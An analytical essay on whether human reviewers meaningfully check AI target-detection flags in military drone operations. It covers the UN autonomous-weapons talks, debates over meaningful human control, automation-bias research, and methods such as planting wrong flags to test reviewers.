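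The United Nations talks cover a narrower subject, lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft from the convention's group of governmental experts (GGE), characterises these systems as weapons combined with other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A detector that only draws boxes can't engage a target, so it falls outside the definition.

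The definition does cover some weapons that people supervise closely. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the group adopted its final text that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The Pentagon could treat such a drone as semi-autonomous because of how people use it, but on the chair's reading, the UN text would probably cover it because of what it could do alone.

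The experts adopted their non-binding text by consensus on 5 September 2026. It affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control. The United States and Russia had insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, or to whether systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. IANS, relaying a report in the *Washington Post*, says the two countries also removed a requirement for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, the provision closest to a flag reviewer's job.

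People interpret the remaining words about control differently. Turkey's delegate told the meeting that references to human judgement and control create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and don't require constant direct control.

In November 2026 the convention's review conference considered the text and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions require consensus, so the objectors could block it. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so "develop" replaced it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks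 to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

| Standard | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding | Yes, because it applies to the attack whatever tools people use |
| Directive 3000.09 | US policy, with an update ordered | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration | Not legally binding | Yes |
| UN experts' text | Not legally binding | No |

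The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants stricter limits than the experts agreed on. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects may be in military use only briefly, and the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. A pickup with a gun bolted to it is arguably military only because of how someone uses it, so the proposal might not allow an autonomous weapon to attack it. The proposal would place no limit on a detector that flags the pickup for a reviewer who has 20 seconds to decide. Strict rules for autonomous weapons could therefore encourage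 armed forces to add a hurried approval and call the system decision support.

### Tested systems and trained people

Some defenders of the American approach think that a general demand for human control focuses on the wrong thing. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She would rely on testing, training, doctrine and clear rules of responsibility, with as much human judgement as the situation calls for. She thinks armed forces are well placed to do this because they have unusual power over how their people use equipment. She also warns that compulsory human control can cause accidents by adding to the load on people under stress.

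Her best example is the F/A-18, a fighter the US Navy launches from aircraft carriers by catapult. During the launch, the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle. Under the manual, pilots must keep their hands off the stick because correcting the angle makes a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible. If a detector were as dependable as that computer, a reviewer who kept overruling it would cause deaths.

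The Pentagon's public position also puts responsibility on commanders. An official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". On this view, an accountable commander's approval is enough for meaningful human control if the system has passed its tests and the staff know its limits. The commander can weigh the whole operation, unlike a reviewer looking at one truck, and everyone knows whom to hold accountable.

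The catapult comparison has a weakness, though, because testing proves much less about a detector in a new district than about a flight computer on a familiar deck. Engineers can specify the right launch angle in advance, and a crew soon finds out if the computer gets it wrong. But nobody can list in advance every fact that would make a truck civilian, and after a strike, people may never learn that it was. Accountability also works mostly after the event. It gives the commander a strong reason to be careful, but he can't act on a pipe that nobody has told him about.

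Kahn could accept much of this, because she objects to a token human as strongly as the campaigners do. "Appropriate" judgement might well require a slow check of a parked truck. She disagrees with them mainly about whether to make that check a fixed requirement or leave it to the armed forces.

### Time, information and the power to refuse

The campaigners don't want to leave meaningful human control to the armed forces. Under their demands, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the flagged truck, information that doesn't come from the detector, and the power to reject the flag without being penalized. Article 36's requirements already include most of this. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, adds that responsibility is only possible with meaningful control. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key part of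 that control.

The case for giving reviewers time, independent evidence and freedom to reject flags is that each is useless without the other two. A reviewer with ten minutes and only the detector's label has nothing to check it against. If she has radar data and old footage but only 12 seconds, she can't use them. And if her superiors count rejected flags as delays, she may see that the object flagged as a gun is a pipe and still click "accept". Experiments also suggest that people resist wrong advice better when they can judge the object for themselves.

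Longer checks, however, mean that reviewers examine fewer flags. Four reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each flag can check 720 an hour. If each check must take two minutes, they can check only 120 and leave the other 600 unexamined. Some of those 600 may be armed trucks on their way to a convoy, whose soldiers have a claim to protection too. A fixed minimum time would also make no sense for a truck that has already opened fire.

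Supporters of the three conditions can answer that a unit can gain time without leaving flags unexamined if it sets a stricter threshold and accepts that more targets will go unflagged. In the earlier example of two thresholds, the strict setting raised about a sixth as many flags as the lenient one, so the same reviewers could spend two minutes on each instead of 20 seconds. It also left three more targets unflagged.

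### Control over thresholds and target categories

The choice of threshold affects more people than any single review. In the example, the lenient threshold led reviewers to confirm about six more harmless objects for each extra target, and someone chose that threshold before the first flag appeared. This is the best argument for moving oversight away from single flags and towards the threshold, the categories of object that the detector may mark, and regular audits of the results.

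Early reports on the Israeli system Lavender described people approving its recommendations within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, a critic who timed individual approvals would have missed the most important decision, which was what confidence levels to accept.

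An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues more broadly for redesigning oversight, because armed forces can't keep their present form of human review and also get the full speed of AI. It wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must remain human. British targeting practice suggests a possible division. A legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful ("could we"), and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise ("should we"). The article gives the example of a commander who is a lawful target but is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. It argues that no algorithm can decide whether killing him is worth ending the talks.

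The article also proposes using AI to improve the review, for instance by having a second system argue against each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It calls for a record of every recommendation that investigators can follow. After an American strike in Kabul in 2021 killed the wrong people, a review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can't do that if a system chose the target through a process nobody can trace.

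Approval given in advance can become outdated as the situation changes. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers each of them. Approving a category of targets raises the same problem for the truck. A commander who approves "pickups with mounted guns" in the morning can't know that one driver will try to surrender in the afternoon. The duty to verify applies to each attack, and an audit afterward can't protect the people in the truck.

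The War on the Rocks article also acknowledges that software that sorts the options can determine which ones a commander sees without the commander noticing, and that questioning its reasoning may use up the time it saved. The article still calls for people to make substantive judgements at high speed, so control over thresholds would supplement the checks on individual flags. Whether a unit could then safely shorten those checks depends on how many mistakes the other safeguards catch.

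### Whether fast review is only a formality

Other critics doubt that any such repair will work at the speeds now common, and the harshest version of this view is that a reviewer's approval changes only who gets the blame. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned after the cuts to the UN text that weaker rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without effective human control.

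According to War on the Rocks, the United States reportedly carried out about 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of one roughly every 86 seconds. This average shows that the pace was high, but it doesn't show how long anyone looked at a target, because people can work on several targets at once. If 20 people each handled separate targets, they would have nearly half an hour per strike. The figure also leaves out targets that people rejected, the several people who may work on one strike, and any planning done before the war.

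A review can be meaningful even when it is fast. The West Point cadets had only seconds for each aircraft but seldom followed wrong advice, while people in the faster drone experiment often did. The result also depends on how hard the picture is and whether the reviewer can do the task unaided. A unit can test its own reviewers with flags it knows are wrong to see which group they resemble.

People who agree that fast review is a formality can draw opposite conclusions. Human Rights Watch wants binding limits on the machines, while the revised American manual says the military "may" have to adopt completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future warfare. If the reviewer contributes nothing, the military loses nothing by removing her, so critics who want to slow the process down must also argue that human judgement is worth waiting for.

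### Disagreements about facts and about values

Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Studies of reviewers so far haven't shown how many wrong flags trained analysts catch at 20 seconds each, on real footage with a real detector. The review couldn't fairly be called a formality if they caught nearly all of them, but if they caught almost none, the commander would be relying on a check that does almost nothing, however well the detector had done in its tests. Whether those tests predict how a detector performs in the next war is also a factual question, as is whether a second AI would catch the first one's mistakes or repeat them.

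Other disagreements would remain whatever the results. Suppose a detector working alone led to strikes on one harmless truck for every 100 armed ones, and adding a careful reviewer left that figure unchanged. Someone who cares only about the number of people harmed would remove the reviewer, while someone who believes that a person should judge and answer for every killing would keep her.

Whether finding one more armed truck is worth wrongly confirming six harmless objects is also a question of values. A commander responsible for the convoy and a family living beside the road will probably answer it differently. A better detector changes the ratio, but people must still decide who should bear the risk. The law favors the family to some extent, because it treats people as civilians in case of doubt.

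Some arguments against autonomous weapons combine doubts about the technology with objections in principle. The ICRC opposes autonomous weapons that target people partly because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they wouldn't endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken that objection, but not the objection that a machine should never choose which person to kill.

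## Testing whether a reviewer can stop a wrong flag

An armed force that has a person review the detector's flags before a strike assumes that the reviewer will stop some of the wrong ones. An evaluator can test this assumption before an operation by comparing results with and without the reviewer and by planting wrong flags. During the operation, the software's records provide more evidence, but they are easy to misread.

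### People, detector and both together

The evaluator needs recorded clips in which someone has established what each vehicle was. One group of reviewers judges the clips without flags, and the detector processes the same clips alone. A second, similar group judges them with flags, under the time limit they would have at work. If there are too few reviewers for two groups, the same people can judge the clips both ways, some starting with flags and others without, with enough time between sessions to forget the clips.

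An evaluator needs the detector's own result to learn whether people add anything to its flags, even though nobody plans to let the detector decide alone. Without that result, the evaluator learns only whether the flags help people.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

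The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone beat people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. These are three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
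| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Classifying images, with the AI passing on those it expected a person to judge better | 67% | 75% | 84% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule it in the wrong places. The arithmetic makes this costly when the AI is accurate:

change in accuracy = (AI's wrong answers × share corrected) − (AI's right answers × share overruled)

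Suppose a detector is right on 90% of vehicles. A reviewer who overrules 5% of its right answers lowers accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, so she must correct 45% of its wrong answers to match the detector alone. In the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, people with delayed advice were less accurate than the AI alone because they overruled too many of its right answers.

### How far the averages apply to drone video

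The experiments differed so much that the average can't predict the result for any one unit. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. Trained and untrained participants had the same average shortfall, 0.23, but the p-values in that part of the table don't match the intervals beside them, so it's better not to rely on the comparison.

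Vaccaro and colleagues did not count how many tasks were military, and the tasks they discuss in detail are civilian. Only eight of the 370 results involved video. In those, the human and AI together did about as well as the better of the two alone, with a wide margin of error. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same studies and found that all of them took place in a laboratory or online, with participants doing one task at a time. A reviewer with messages to answer and a queue of flags works under harder conditions.

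Berger and colleagues have another reason for thinking the average is too pessimistic. In the typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned whether they were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included experiments that gave feedback. In those experiments, people and AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations. In the rest, they did worse by 0.17. Berger and colleagues put the probability that feedback goes with better results at 84%, which they call tentative evidence.

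The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. The combination fell short by 0.31 when people got explanations but no feedback, and came out ahead by 0.30 when they got both, though the second figure is based on 24 results and could be zero. Berger and colleagues count 172 results with explanations, while the original analysis counted 142, and they don't explain the discrepancy. No experiment gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies may have caused the contrast between results with and without feedback.

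Berger and colleagues are probably right that people could do better with AI than most experiments suggest. But the experiments with worse results may be more realistic for drone video, because reviewers seldom find out whether a flag was correct.

Accuracy is also a poor score for targeting, since a missed armed truck and a wrongly confirmed farm truck lower it equally. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend weighting errors by how much harm they do, and note that a person may be worth having if she prevents rare but terrible mistakes, even if the AI is more accurate on average. An evaluator should therefore report wrong confirmations and missed targets separately for people alone, the detector alone, and both together.

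### Planting wrong flags

The comparison shows how much the reviewer changes the overall result. To find out how often reviewers stop a wrong flag, the evaluator can plant some in an exercise with recorded footage. He puts boxes labelled "armed vehicle" around trucks he knows are unarmed, mixes them with correct flags, and counts how many of the wrong flags the reviewers accept. According to Romeo and Conti, agreement with wrong advice was the most common measure of automation bias in the 35 studies they reviewed, only five of which concerned national security.

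Suppose reviewers accept 6 of 60 planted flags, or 10%. Another 60 flags would probably give a slightly different result, so the evaluator needs a range. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate one, gives

range = [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is the share of planted flags accepted (0.10), n is the number of planted flags (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 5% to 20%. A commander who hears "10%" should know that reviewers might accept anywhere from one wrong flag in 20 to one in five.

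Reviewers who reject all 60 planted wrong flags could still have a true acceptance rate of up to about 5%. At a 5% rate, the chance that they would reject all 60 is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need about 300 planted flags with none accepted.

Both calculations treat each flag as an independent test, which makes the results look more certain than they are. If six reviewers each judged ten planted flags, one careless reviewer could account for all six acceptances. The overall acceptance rate would still be 10%, but that reviewer's rate would be 60% and everyone else's would be zero. A different six reviewers might do much better or worse, so the evaluator should report results for each person and test as many people as possible.

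The planted set also needs correct flags and unmarked targets. Without correct flags, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Unmarked targets test whether reviewers notice what the AI missed. Romeo and Conti report that people in a 2024 experiment by Matzen and colleagues found this harder than spotting a false alarm.

The review also covers an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which people deciding on teachers' contracts followed advice more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype. Reviewers might similarly be quicker to confirm a pipe as a gun in a district where they expect the enemy, so some of the planted trucks should be in places where they don't expect the enemy.

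### Making planted errors plausible and rare

The best source of wrong flags to plant in a test is the detector's own past mistakes, such as an irrigation pipe that it labelled a gun and that someone later identified correctly on the ground. Easier errors, such as a cow labelled "armed vehicle", would test only whether reviewers are paying attention, and the results would overstate how well they catch the detector's real mistakes.

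Errors can also be too hard to catch. If a truck is six pixels wide, nobody can tell a pipe from a gun, so accepting a wrong flag shows a limit of the camera. The evaluator can check for this by showing the same pictures to reviewers without a box or label. If they call 8% of the harmless trucks armed, and reviewers who see the flags accept 10%, the flags added only about two percentage points to the error rate. Training reviewers better on the detector would then do little good, while a closer camera might help a lot.

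Planted errors must also be rare. A reviewer who sees a wrong flag every few minutes becomes suspicious for the rest of the test, then relaxes when she returns to a detector that is wrong once in a hundred flags. Announcing that the day's flags include planted errors would have much the same effect, though reviewers can know that tests happen without knowing when.

Keeping errors rare makes the test slow. If 1% of flags are wrong in normal work, a test with 60 planted errors needs 6,000 flags to match that rate, and reviewing them at 20 seconds each takes more than 33 hours. With the lenient detector from the earlier example, where fewer than one flag in ten is correct, a reviewer would see 60 wrong flags among the first 66 or so, in about 22 minutes. The test therefore takes longest for the accurate detectors that people are most likely to trust too much.

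An experiment on a simulated search for tornado survivors shows that unannounced errors are useful in a test but hard to make rare. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people direct drones while software suggested flight paths. The suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning, and poor ones could lead a drone out of the search area or through smoke.

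People who looked at the suggestions before deciding accepted far more of the good ones than the poor ones, averaging 0.71 and 0.26, though the paper doesn't make clear whether these are shares or numbers per set. Nearly half of the participants hadn't noticed any change in quality, but even they accepted good suggestions more often. However, half of the suggestions came from periods when quality was poor, and the work was fairly light, so people had a reason to check and time to do it. The experiment can't show how they would treat rare mistakes under a heavier workload.

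Planting errors in live operations would make the test realistic, but someone might act on a false target, which is a worse problem than an unrealistic test. If a unit does it at all, the software must make it impossible to nominate a planted flag. In an exercise, evaluators can follow each accepted flag through the target folder, the legal advice and the commander's decision. If reviewers accept six wrong flags and later staff stop only one, the reviewer is nearly the last real check on what is in the truck bed.

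### Reading the records

Exercises happen only occasionally, but the software can record every shift. Ranes and colleagues summarise an earlier review that rated measures of behaviour above questionnaires and bodily signals for studying trust in aviation medicine. The review's recommended measures include how long a person takes to respond to a prompt and how often the person overrides the automation, even when it is right.

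Time per flag is the easiest of these measures to misread. Four seconds may be enough for an expert looking at a bare truck bed in sunlight, and a reviewer who leaves a flag open for three minutes may have been answering a message. Comparing review times for easy and hard pictures is more informative. A reviewer who spends four seconds on both is probably not adjusting her effort to the difficulty.

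The software can also record what the reviewer opened before deciding. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting available evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. If the reviewer accepted a planted flag without enlarging the picture, this suggests weak bias. If she enlarged it, looked up the earlier footage and still accepted the flag, she may have shown strong bias or may have misread the picture. The evaluator would have to ask her to find out which.

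In the tornado experiment, people opened 81% of 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, but that doesn't show they checked them, because they were only looking at the software's own proposal drawn on a map. For flags, the record should separate views of the detector's close-up from views of independent sources such as radar. It should also include flags that nobody touched. Hartzler and colleagues couldn't analyse the 4% of sets that people ignored, because the software stored no time when people took no action.

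Finally, the records should show whether a rejection has any effect. The evaluator can count how many rejected flags went forward, and check who overruled the reviewer and whether that person looked at the picture. He can also look for targets that staff nominated before the review was complete. An exercise can test a harder case, in which the reviewer accepts a flag and notices the pipe two minutes later. If she cannot recall the nomination, or has to persuade three people first, she lost control of it when she clicked "accept".

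### What a low rejection rate means

Suppose two units each review 1,000 flags and reject 20 of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags raised | 10 | 200 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 9 | 20 |
| Correct flags rejected | 11 | 0 |
| Rejection rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong flags accepted | 1 | 180 |

A unit with a good detector and attentive reviewers can have the same low rejection rate as a unit with a poor detector and reviewers who approve nearly everything. If a report gave only that rate, readers couldn't tell the two units apart, and both critics and defenders of the system could cite it.

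The simplest way to tell the units apart is to take a random sample of accepted flags and have people judge them again with plenty of time and independent sources, without seeing the AI's label. Among 100 accepted flags from each unit, the checkers would expect to find about 18 wrong ones in Unit B and probably none in Unit A. Checking 100 flags at ten minutes each would take only about 17 hours. A sample of rejected flags would show how many real targets the reviewers turned away. The checkers will miss some errors too, so these counts are minimums.

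The rejection rate should also change with conditions. If the detector works worse in dust, attentive reviewers should reject more flags on dusty days, so a rate that stays at 2% in all weather is a bad sign. The rate should change with the detector's threshold as well. In the earlier example, reviewers who accept 95% of correct flags and 10% of false ones would reject about 52% of flags at the strict setting and 83% at the lenient one. A unit that rejected only 2% at either setting would be approving almost every false alarm.

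A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous as a low one, since reviewers may be catching false alarms or rejecting correct flags. Commanders also shouldn't set a target rate, because reviewers who must reject 5% of flags can meet the target by rejecting any 5%.

### Training and experience of failures

If the tests show that reviewers accept too many wrong flags, an obvious first remedy is practice at recognising weapons in video. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. Kücking and colleagues had 210 nurses and doctors assess wounds with an AI's help, and those with special training in wound care agreed less often with its wrong advice, though they may also have differed from the others in other ways. Dikmen and Burns provide more direct support because they gave non-experts knowledge about the subject, and these participants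 relied less on wrong predictions.

Skill offers only limited protection, however. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 27 radiologists read breast scans. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The West Point cadets did much better with wrong advice, but their task was easier and they gave their own answer first. Training takes people off shift, but it doesn't add to the time each flag takes and may make the work easier.

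Reviewers can also practise on the detector's failures. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors with it but underestimated what it could do. Similarly, people in the tornado experiment whose mission began with poor suggestions rejected more good ones later. Reviewers trained this way may therefore miss targets. Mixing failures with successes in realistic proportions would probably reduce that risk, though it also makes the training longer.

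Merely telling people that an AI makes errors has had mixed results. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on choosing job applicants, a warning that the AI could be wrong made people check its recommendations more. In another study, negative information about AI made no significant difference to radiologists. A warning takes a minute, so it is worth giving, but a unit shouldn't rely on it.

The analysis by Berger and colleagues makes feedback on individual decisions look more promising. The main drawback is that someone has to establish the truth about each truck. Planted flags avoid that work because the evaluator already knows the answer, and going through 60 of them at a minute each takes an hour. Reviewers will remember those pictures, so the next test needs new ones.

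### Pauses, justifications and second reviewers

Other remedies change the procedure for each flag. Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with three ways of making people think first. People had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or give an answer before seeing it. These methods reduced agreement with wrong advice more than explanations did, and people did about equally well with either approach when the advice was right. But participants found the methods more demanding and liked them less, so reviewers given a choice would probably pick ordinary explanations, even though they are less effective.

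Pausing for ten seconds on each of 600 flags an hour also adds 100 minutes of work, which would take nearly two more reviewers. If the unit can't provide them, reviewers will have less time to look at the picture. Like judging before seeing the label, the pause is best kept for flags that someone may nominate for a strike.

Requiring a written reason for each acceptance is meant to make reviewers look for one. None of the experiments discussed here tested this for flags. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility didn't significantly change how much they checked. Requiring reviewers to name something visible, such as a barrel above the cab, might work better than a general reminder, but a busy reviewer could paste the same sentence every time. At 15 seconds each, writing reasons for the 38 flags that reviewers accept at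 the lenient setting would add almost ten minutes to the 73 minutes they already need. Asking for reasons only when someone rejects a flag would be worse than asking for none, because it would make accepting easier than rejecting.

A second reviewer could check the same 38 accepted flags, of which 18 are correct and 20 false. This would take about 13 minutes. If she is as accurate as the first reviewer and their errors are independent, she will accept only two of the false flags and reject about one of the correct ones. If she repeats the first reviewer's mistake on half of the false flags, she will accept ten.

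In the study by Baker and colleagues, shared advice led simulated teams into shared errors, so the second reviewer should see neither the AI's label nor the first reviewer's decision. She may still guess that the first reviewer accepted every truck she sees. Mixing in an equal number of rejected flags would keep her from knowing which ones were accepted and might recover some real targets, but it would double her review time to 25 minutes.

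A unit that adopts any of these remedies can't learn from a small test whether it worked. If reviewers accepted 6 of 60 planted flags before the change and 3 of 60 after it, chance could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 10% to 5%, the evaluator would need about 435 planted flags before the change and 435 after it. Few units could manage that alone, but several that use the same detector could run the same test and combine their results.
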